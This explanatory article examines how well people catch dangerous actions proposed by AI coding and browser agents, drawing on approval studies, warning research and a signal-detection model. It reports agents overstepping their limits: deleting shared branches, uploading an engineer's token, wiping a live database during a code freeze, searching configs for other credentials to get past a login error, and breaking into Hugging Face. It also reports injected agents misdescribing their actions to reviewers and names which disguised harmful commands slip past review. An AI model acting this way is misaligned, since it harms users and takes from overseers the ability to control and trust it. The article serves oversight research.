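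Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured one source of such mistakes in 300 simulated conversations. A user delegated a certain kind of work to an agent, and a colleague then requested something outside it, without forging permission or using other manipulation. Three current models carried out the colleague's request in about 30–36% of cases when they had no earlier examples of permitted requests. With examples, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

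Anthropic's log records real cases of overeager agents. One deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, where the company keeps code, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. The 52 dangerous actions used to test the classifier came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so human refusals stopped some real dangerous actions, although Anthropic doesn't say how many.

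In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a user's live database without asking for approval, even though the user had declared a code freeze. An approval step could have prevented the deletion, because the user had good reason to refuse the command.

### What a reviewer can judge from the request

Refusing an action is more useful when the user couldn't repair the damage later, and an approver is more likely to refuse when the danger is visible in the request. Four common kinds of action differ on both points.

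| Action | Can the user undo the harm? | Does the request show the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Only with a backup or earlier version | Usually, if it lists what will go |
| Sending information out | No, once someone has copied it | It shows the recipient, but often not the contents |
| Spending money | Sometimes, through a refund or cancellation | Mostly, if it gives the item, price and payee |
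| Changing permissions or credentials | The change, yes; its consequences, often not | It shows the change, but judging it takes expertise |

Approval works well for deletions when the request lists what will be deleted. If an agent misunderstands "clean up" and asks to delete branches on the shared server, a user who sees the list of branches can spot the mistake at once. A pattern that matches branch names is harder to judge because the user has to work out which branches it matches. The command also doesn't show whether a backup exists or whether colleagues still need the data. Approval matters less for edits to files under version control, because the user can restore the earlier text.

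Sending information is harder to review and usually impossible to reverse. Deleting a public post, for example, doesn't delete the copies other people have made. The destination is the easiest part to check. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company policy that lets Codex reach expected destinations freely, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This policy would catch an upload to an attacker's server, but not the invoice file, which was going to a familiar recipient. To judge whether to send that file, the reviewer has to open it and remember the original instruction.

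Purchases suit approval better, because one line can show the item, price and seller, and the user knows whether they wanted it. Chrome's agent needs explicit approval for purchases, according to AINews' *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*. An approval request can still omit that a subscription renews each month, or that a planted review influenced the agent's choice of product. Refunds limit the damage from some bad purchases, but a transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. The travel refund is harder to judge, because the amount and payee could look right even though the claimed approval is false.

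Changes to permissions and credentials are the easiest to underestimate. A user can revoke a key or turn logging back on, but can't undo what someone did in the meantime, and may never learn what it was if logging was off. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block actions that disable logging, install new access keys or alter the agent's own permissions. An approval request may show any of these actions as a short technical command that an experienced administrator would question but many other users would not.

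A search for credentials can look even more ordinary. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Programmers routinely read configuration files, so a reviewer would have to notice that the agent was looking for a way around the error, and that any token it found might belong to a different task.

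## How often do people approve a dangerous action?

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss danger by planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones and counting how many of the planted requests reviewers approve. The overall approval rate in normal use doesn't show this. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%, but most of those requests were probably harmless. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests. If 5 of those 1,000 were dangerous, the refusals could include all five or none of them, so users could be approving anywhere from 0% to 100% of dangerous requests.

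### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered approval requests. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

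The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands and approved the other 910 (86.4%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop suggests approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

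With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less certain how well the test reflects real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers have more reason to read a command before approving it when their own files and passwords are at risk. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but the study seems more likely to overstate how careless developers are with their own machines.

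The testers' skill level is also unclear. The article's text describes them as professional testers, but a chart caption that the blogger Simon Willison quotes calls them "paid developers". Someone who tests software for a living may read shell commands less easily than someone who writes them every day.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and was replacing manual review with the classifier it was testing. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which offers some protection against bias. But the article includes no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or how closely the commands resembled those the classifier was built to catch. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in this test, compared with 17% in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The planted commands may have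 been easier to catch than real ones, or the classifier may have improved between the tests.

The article's most serious omission is how often the testers refused safe commands. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If they refused about 3% of the safe ones, the same rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests overall, they showed a weak ability to tell the two apart, but if they refused about 14% of both, they showed no such ability. The article also omits this rate for the classifier.

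### A game with a threat in every third command

A browser game provides more detail on which commands people miss. Players had one minute to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. They knew what to look for, because scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game, asked readers how well they could tell dangerous commands from benign ones under time pressure. Players lost points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and the game froze for a few seconds after a mistake.

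scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 runs, or about ten commands per run. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed about a third of them, with a mean accuracy of 66.3%. The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat.

| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the machine | 11.7% |
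| Lasting change to the system | Planting a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a popular one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading the file that holds Amazon cloud keys | 35.0% |

Players were good at spotting destructive commands but much worse at spotting commands that steal data. Reading a key file changes nothing on the computer, and the command looks like many others that an agent runs to gather information.

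The threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. In a JavaScript project, "npm run" starts whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name that follows. Here, the script measured the program's size and sent a report to an outside server. Players could have seen this in the agent's history, just above the request, which showed the script's contents. They approved two similar commands, "npm run setup" and "npm run deploy", 48.0% and 44.9% of the time. Across all three commands, players missed the threat in 52.5% of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attacks of this type.

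Reviewers were thus almost twice as likely to approve a harmful script behind a familiar name. The "cargo build" request had the same weakness, as a routine command ran a malicious script from an outside library. The game also showed that displaying the script's text is not enough if the reviewer reads only the command.

Players also refused many commands that were meant to be harmless:

- 59% of decisions blocked a command that made the project download packages from the company's own server.
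- 45% blocked the deletion of a folder of build output, which the next build would recreate.
- 43% blocked a command to stop whatever program was using a particular network port, a common fix after a crash.

scalex.dev singles these out as commands that players routinely blocked, so they don't show how often players refused safe commands overall. The distribution of results suggests that some people did well by refusing a lot. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% managed it while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

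Some of the game's labels are open to dispute. Players split almost evenly over a command to display the shell's settings file, with 45.9% approving it. The command would expose access keys to the agent if the developer keeps them in that file, as many do, but is otherwise harmless. Players can't tell whether the file contains keys, which a real reviewer would know.

The players chose to take part, and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum for programmers where the game attracted attention. Anyone could play repeatedly and learn the commands, so the 40,000 runs may have come from far fewer people. These factors probably raised the scores, while time pressure probably lowered them.

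### An assistant that does more than the user asked

Neither study reports how often people approved safe requests overall. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured approval of both safe and dangerous requests. The 113 participants were US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them.

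The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action could tell necessary requests from out-of-scope ones fairly well. They approved 94.1% of the necessary requests, but they also approved 96 of the 238 requests (40.3%) for out-of-scope actions, which nobody had asked for.

The assistant's proposal to call the airport to confirm the flight raised the overall approval rate, because 88.2% of people approved it. Without the phone call, the overall rate drops to 32.4%. Approval of the other six actions ranged from 20.6% for a public post saying that the user was travelling to 35.3% for several actions, including reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

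Approving the call may not have been a mistake, because a participant could notice that it went beyond the task and still think it was a good idea. Yan's rate therefore measures approval of unrequested actions, which aren't necessarily harmful. The approvals for reading private messages (also 35.3%) are harder to explain this way. Every request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, so participants didn't need technical knowledge to understand it. They had also just answered questions about which kinds of action an assistant should take without asking, which probably made them more alert. But the money and messages weren't theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own.

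People may also fail to notice an attack when they watch an agent at work. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), a study of agents that operate web pages, reports that participants were as willing to delegate tasks after seeing agents face privacy and security attacks as they had been before. This held for all six types of attack. Participants may not have realized the tasks contained attacks, or they may have noticed and not minded.

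### Why 13.6% and 66% can both be right

The three approval studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a reviewer's answers.

| | Anthropic | scalex.dev | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,053 paid testers | Self-selected players, over 40,000 runs | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Expected threats? | No | Yes | No, but had just answered questions about permissions |
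| How common threats were | One request per session | About 34% of commands | 7 of 18 actions |
| Time pressure | None reported | One minute per run | None reported |
| What counted as a threat | A clearly dangerous command | 37 commands of varying subtlety | An action beyond the user's request |
| Unsafe approval rate | 86.4% | About a third | 40.3% |
| Legitimate approval rate | Not reported | Not reported overall | 94.1% |

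Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught 13.6% of threats, measures how often people notice a dangerous command when they have no particular reason to look for one. Players of the game caught roughly 66%, but they were looking for dangerous commands, so their result measures how well people recognize one. The two figures shouldn't be averaged, and both can be correct.

Players and testers differed most on the commands that seem most alike. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while testers approved 86.4% of the commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of that difference unless the testers knew far less about shell commands than the players did. The testers probably approved many commands that they would have recognized as dangerous if asked.

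Anthropic's test design is closer to daily use than the game's, because real dangerous requests are also rare and arrive unannounced. In the earlier example, injections cause an agent to make one dangerous request every 50 days, or about seven a year. A reviewer who performed like Anthropic's testers would approve about six of the seven, while one who performed like the game's players would approve two or three. Real users have more at stake than the testers did, which should help them, but they also see dangerous requests less often than once a session.

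The game is better for comparing kinds of command because players faced all of them under the same conditions. Its results suggest that more alertness would prevent most approvals of plainly destructive commands but far fewer approvals of harmful scripts with ordinary names. Even players looking for threats missed those scripts about half the time.

### Checking the finished work

Many users let the agent run and check its work afterwards. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. In each of six short tasks, a coding agent wrote one function. Two of the functions had a silent defect, meaning that they broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their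 own inputs and question the agent.

They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They rarely skipped checking, since in 65 of the cases they did something beyond the compulsory automatic check. The trouble was in what they checked:

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
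| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects by reading and editing the code directly. In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a customer's charges minus refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

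Participants seldom realized that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their success rate rose from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three, after they had seen their results, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose. These were ordinary bugs, and an attacker would try to make a planted flaw harder to find.

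In public software projects, coding agents submit their changes as pull requests, which a person can review before merging them into the main program. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) used two language models to look for security weaknesses in 16,112 file changes from 4,022 of these pull requests. The models flagged at least one weakness in 38.9% of the pull requests. Most of the flagged items involved how projects obtain outside software, such as installing a package without specifying its exact version, which is poor practice but often not dangerous in itself.

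Passwords and access keys left in code are a clearer test of review. Sakib and colleagues found that automated and human review together missed 81.1% of the genuine ones before the changes were merged. In a poster, Sakib and colleagues report that 14 of the 74 genuine secrets drew a warning, all from automated tools, so human reviewers apparently reported none.

This is weaker evidence about human approval than it appears. The poster labels the 60 secrets without a warning "silently removed", which suggests that somebody noticed at least some of them, perhaps after the merge, and removed them without comment. People had also put 67.6% of the genuine secrets into the code themselves, so most of the failures were not approvals of something an agent had done. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found hard-coded credentials more often in people's pull requests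 (2.2%) than in agents' (0.9%).

A change may also have been merged without anyone looking at it. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) covers pull requests in which an agent changed both a program and the setup that runs it. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of these merged without human inspection. Even among outside contributors with no special rights over a project, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower when the contributor was an agent. If a secret reached the main program without human review, that isn't evidence that a reviewer was careless.

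Better field data would require teams to record what their agents did and what people approved. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions. The study also hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review approval requests less closely. If so, they may stop some of the dangerous commands they approve before those commands finish running, but a count of approvals alone would still record them as failures.

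## Why does attention fade when nearly every request is safe?

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but the experiment doesn't show why. Research on security warnings, luggage screening and cockpit automation points to three possible causes: people stop reading a dialogue they have seen many times, overlook dangers that rarely occur, and stop checking a system that is usually right. All three could affect the same reviewer, but they call for different remedies.

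### Habituation to repeated dialogues

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. A person who used to read a dialogue before clicking starts clicking as soon as it appears.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied this in smartphone users. At the time, Android showed a page just before installation listing what an app could use, such as contacts or location. Users could accept the whole list or cancel. Of 308 users who answered a survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Even among the 42 most concerned about privacy, only 40.5% said they had.

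People may exaggerate their caution in a survey, so the researchers also watched 24 users install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. Four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there.

Three of the people who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many did. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings, so a warning gave users almost no information about whether an app was risky. These few remarks are the study's only direct evidence of habituation, because it didn't follow anyone over time. Habituation also can't explain why ten people had never noticed the list.

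Reading the list might not have helped much either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know that "cargo build" can run an outside library's script won't learn that by reading the command more carefully.

People can also bring a habit from one dialogue to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialogue in 12 variations. Fewer people consented when the request was polite or the button labels made the choice sound voluntary. The more the dialogue resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that licence agreements had trained them to do so, although they inferred this from the pattern of answers and didn't observe the training. If they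 are right, someone using an agent for the first time may already be in the habit of approving anything that looks like a routine consent form.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Chrome and Firefox data to study how people responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often they clicked through to the site anyway.

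| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The warnings about malicious and fake sites filled the whole page, discouraged people from continuing and had a button for leaving. They were also almost always correct. An SSL warning can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but a badly configured server can also trigger it, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two. SSL warnings are therefore more like approval requests, most of which also concern something harmless.

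People clicked through Chrome's most common SSL warning more often and faster than the others. This warning, which appeared when the browser didn't recognize the organization vouching for the site, made up 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of them. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds for the common warning and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but they note that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked normally before, so frequency may not be the whole explanation.

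The design of the warning mattered too. Chrome showed the specific problem in the main text, and users responded differently to different problems. Firefox showed it only in a second dialogue, where users confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the problem was. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button for more detail on only 1.6% of its SSL warnings.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings came from design. Firefox remembered the sites a user had accepted, so it didn't keep repeating the same warning. Chrome didn't let users click through on certain important sites, such as PayPal. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this difference could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

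Akhawe and Felt also found that Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. They suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to ignore some warnings, though they didn't measure skill directly. If so, programmers' expertise may not make them more cautious when they review a coding agent's actions.

The click-through rates were also lower than those in earlier laboratory studies. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because the laboratory felt safe or they wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have approved so many dangerous commands for the same reasons.

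### Overlooking rare dangers

A reviewer who still reads every request may miss a dangerous one because such requests are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the classic experiment, in which participants looked for target objects in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did.

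Trained professionals show the same tendency. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when the same scans were part of a test where it was common. Since the scans were the same, lack of skill can't explain the difference. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. It also says people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this tendency, so telling a reviewer that the task is important may not help much.

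People may also be good at finding common dangers and still miss rare ones. In a luggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who reliably stops deletions could still miss an unfamiliar way of sending data out.

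These misses happen partly because people need stronger evidence before they report something rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that rarity typically reduces both false alarms and correct detections, and that people stop searching sooner when they find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look directly at fewer objects in each image.

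Wandering attention may be another reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on accuracy.

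This result is recent, comes from a tedious task and relies on people reporting their own thoughts. Mind-wandering also doesn't explain every effect of rare targets. People whose minds had wandered took longer to answer when no T was present, whereas people in the group with rare targets answered faster.

Participants in these experiments search images, while an approver usually reads a line or two of text. The task most like theirs is reviewing a long shell script, where one harmful command may appear among many ordinary ones. A short request gives the reviewer little to search through, but the reviewer may still require too much evidence before refusing it.

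### Relying on a system that is usually right

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. It distinguishes complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, from automation bias, in which they rely on its advice instead of checking for themselves. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem that the system doesn't report, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

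In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to notice when the system failed to correct one. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. In a version where monitoring the gauges was the only task, people did well however reliable the system was.

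The results suggest that people neglected the gauges because they had other work to do and the automation seemed dependable. A developer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another is in a similar position. Parasuraman and Manzey report that experts are also susceptible to complacency and automation bias, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

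Approval requests encourage this kind of reliance because the agent has already chosen the action. A reviewer who trusts the agent may take the request as a sign that the action is reasonable. Habituation, by contrast, is a response to the dialogue. Changing the dialogue's appearance might get a habituated reviewer to read it again, but it would give a reviewer who trusts the agent no new reason for doubt. Reliance could also increase as agents improve. An agent that makes fewer mistakes is safer overall, but its reviewer may become less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

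### How much should a careful reviewer miss?

Even a reviewer who pays full attention will miss some dangerous requests if they look like safe ones, and can stop more of them only by refusing more safe requests. All three explanations treat a miss as a failure of attention or judgment, but signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, shows how many misses to expect from a fully attentive reviewer.

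In this theory, refusing a dangerous request is a hit, approving one is a miss, and refusing a safe request is a false alarm. The hit rate is 100% minus the unsafe approval rate, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus the legitimate approval rate.

Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, $x$. Dangerous requests usually look more dangerous than safe ones, but the impressions overlap. The standard model represents them as two bell curves of equal width, centred on 0 for safe requests and on $d'$ ("d-prime") for dangerous ones, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer's sensitivity is $d'$. At $d'=0$ the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of request apart, and a larger $d'$ means less overlap.

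The reviewer refuses any request whose impression exceeds a threshold, $c$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, then

$$\text{hit rate}=\Phi(d'-c),\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\Phi(-c)$$

A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also refuses more safe ones. To find the best threshold, let $p$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, and let $f_d(x)$ and $f_s(x)$ be the heights of the dangerous and safe curves at $x$. Refusing is better when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

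$$p\,f_d(x)\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,f_s(x)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Dividing both sides by $p\,f_s(x)\,C_{\text{miss}}$ gives

$$\frac{f_d(x)}{f_s(x)}>\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The fraction on the left compares how likely the impression is to come from a dangerous request and from a safe one. The reviewer should refuse when this ratio is above $\beta$, which rises as danger becomes rarer and falls as misses become more costly. For the two bell curves, the ratio equals $e^{d'x-d'^2/2}$. Setting it equal to $\beta$ and solving for $x$ gives the best threshold:

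$$c=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{\ln\beta}{d'}$$

Now take a reviewer with $d'=1.5$, for whom a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

| Step | 1 in 100 requests is dangerous | 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 99 × 1/100 = 0.99 | 999 × 1/100 = 9.99 |
| Threshold $c$ | 0.75 + ln(0.99)/1.5 ≈ 0.743 | 0.75 + ln(9.99)/1.5 ≈ 2.284 |
| Hit rate | Φ(0.757) ≈ 78% | Φ(−0.784) ≈ 22% |
| False alarm rate | Φ(−0.743) ≈ 23% | Φ(−2.284) ≈ 1% |

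The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in both columns. When dangerous requests become ten times rarer, the best policy catches 22% of them instead of 78%. Even a careful reviewer may therefore miss most attacks.

More vigilance wouldn't help in the second case, where 100 out of 100,000 requests would be dangerous. With the lower threshold from the first column, the reviewer would catch 78 of them instead of 22, but would also refuse about 22,800 safe requests instead of 1,100. At the assumed costs, this is worse than approving everything.

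But this conclusion depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The example assumes a miss is 100 times as bad. If a false alarm wastes one minute, a miss is then equivalent to 100 wasted minutes, which is far too little for a leaked customer database. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, $\beta$ is again close to 1 when 1 in 1,000 requests is unsafe, and the reviewer should catch about 78% of unsafe requests and accept the extra refusals.

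People may not adjust enough for how serious a miss would be. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* studied searches in which rarer targets carried larger rewards. The larger rewards helped people find rare targets, but how often a target appeared affected their search more than its reward did. A reviewer might therefore become too willing to approve requests because dangerous ones are rare, even when missing a single one would do great harm.

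Improving sensitivity works much better than lowering the threshold. With $d'=3$ in the second column, the ideal reviewer would catch about 77% of dangerous requests and still refuse only about 1% of safe ones. But sensitivity is hard to improve by changing how people search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce rare-target misses, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

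A $d'$ of 1.5 is plausible for approval requests. The two approval rates in Yan's study correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.8 if we treat all the participants' answers as one reviewer's.

A high threshold alone makes it harder to explain why Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous, so an attentive person should have had a high $d'$. A reviewer with $d'=3$ and the same cost ratio would have caught most of them, even when expecting only 1 dangerous request in 1,000. If the testers also refused 3% of safe commands, their $d'$ was only about 0.8. They may have thought a miss mattered little in a test environment, which would raise the best threshold, but inattention probably played a part too.

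### Does a 97% approval rate show that people aren't reading?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, and cites the rejection rate for plans as evidence that users examine other kinds of dialogue more closely.

The 97% approval rate Anthropic observed doesn't by itself show that reviewers stop paying attention. The ideal reviewer in the example reads every request and would still approve about 98.9% of them when 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If nearly every request is safe, an attentive reviewer and one who never reads will give almost the same answers.

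The comparison with plans is more informative, because it shows that Claude Code's users don't approve everything. But people have more reasons to reject a plan. A safe plan can still be based on a misunderstanding of the task, involve too much work or use an approach the user dislikes. Rejecting it wastes little effort, since the agent hasn't done the work yet. Once users have accepted the general approach, they usually have little reason to object to a request to run a test. Users may therefore read both kinds of dialogue equally carefully and still reject far more plans.

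Saved settings also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. These rules remove some requests from the count, often including routine ones that a user would always approve. The remaining requests may deserve more scrutiny than a typical command. If so, a 97% approval rate is more worrying than it would be for all commands. Anthropic doesn't report what kinds of request remain.

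Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, with the rate dropping from 17% to 5%. If they had become harder to alarm, they would also have refused fewer safe commands, and their $d'$ would have stayed the same. If they had stopped reading, they would have refused safe and dangerous commands at increasingly similar rates, and their $d'$ would have fallen towards zero. Without the refusal rate for safe commands, the drop fits either explanation.

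## Why can a well-made injection deceive an attentive reviewer?

A reviewer who reads every word of a request can still approve an attack. The request may lack the evidence that would reveal the danger, even though nobody has lied to the reviewer. Reading it more carefully won't help, because the reviewer needs more information. Or the request may include a false account of the action, written by an agent that an attacker is steering. The reviewer then needs a source other than the agent.

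### When nothing on the screen is wrong

The request to send report.csv gives the reviewer nothing to object to. To judge it, the reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, exactly what is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. Hossain and colleagues point out that a conventional approval request shows part of what is about to happen and omits the rest.

They treat the correct verdict on an action as a function of three things:

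$$V=V(P,S,a)$$

Here $P$ is the user's policy, $S$ is the record of what has happened so far (including which data each file came from), and $a$ is the pending action. A violation is local if $P$ and $a$ are enough to recognize it, and cumulative if $S$ is also needed.

Suppose the assistant builds report.csv from totals in one session and from raw rows in another. The policy and the proposed send are the same both times, so the reviewer sees the same screen. If they approve that screen with probability $q$, then for these two requests

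$$\text{unsafe approval rate}=q=\text{legitimate approval rate}$$

In signal detection terms, $d'$ is zero for this pair, however attentive the reviewer is.

A reviewer who opens the file can tell raw invoice rows from totals, but can't always tell where the contents came from. A sales figure copied from a confidential forecast looks the same as one copied from a public report. A full log of the agent's steps would show the source, but the reviewer would have to work out which entries matter for the current request. Hossain and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a new approval screen.

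Sometimes the fact a reviewer needs isn't in the agent's records either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which either said the assistant was already authorized to act or made a neutral request. Two injection detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors read only the emails, which contained none of the usual attack phrases. A person reading the same email would also need outside knowledge, such as whether they had ever given that permission.

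### Relying on a compromised agent's account

An approval request often combines facts from the harness with text from the agent. The harness can show the tool and its arguments exactly as it will execute them. The agent may also explain what the action is for and why the task needs it. An injection that steers the agent's actions can steer this explanation too.

An agent's explanation can be false even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. An agent that has accepted a forged approval may repeat it as fact, and the reviewer then reads the attacker's claim in their own assistant's words. Asking the agent for more detail doesn't help much, because the answer comes from the same misled agent. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the calls the agent makes and never reads the agent's description of them.

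Investigators had a similar problem with AI models that read agents' records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with help from models similar to those involved. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist called this analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' reasoning often swayed it. The failure was in the models rather than in people, but it happened even though the investigators already knew the agents had misbehaved.

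Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) use the term "agent-mediated deception" for deceiving a user through their own agent, and contrast it with phishing. Phishing messages arrive uninvited from strangers, and many people have learned to be suspicious of them. An agent's message concerns a task the user delegated. Li and colleagues argue that the user's main question therefore changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

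Approval requests share one feature with phishing, which is that the harm can't happen until the person says yes. But the usual advice to check who sent the message doesn't help, because the request really comes from the user's own agent.

### 303 people and nine manipulated agents

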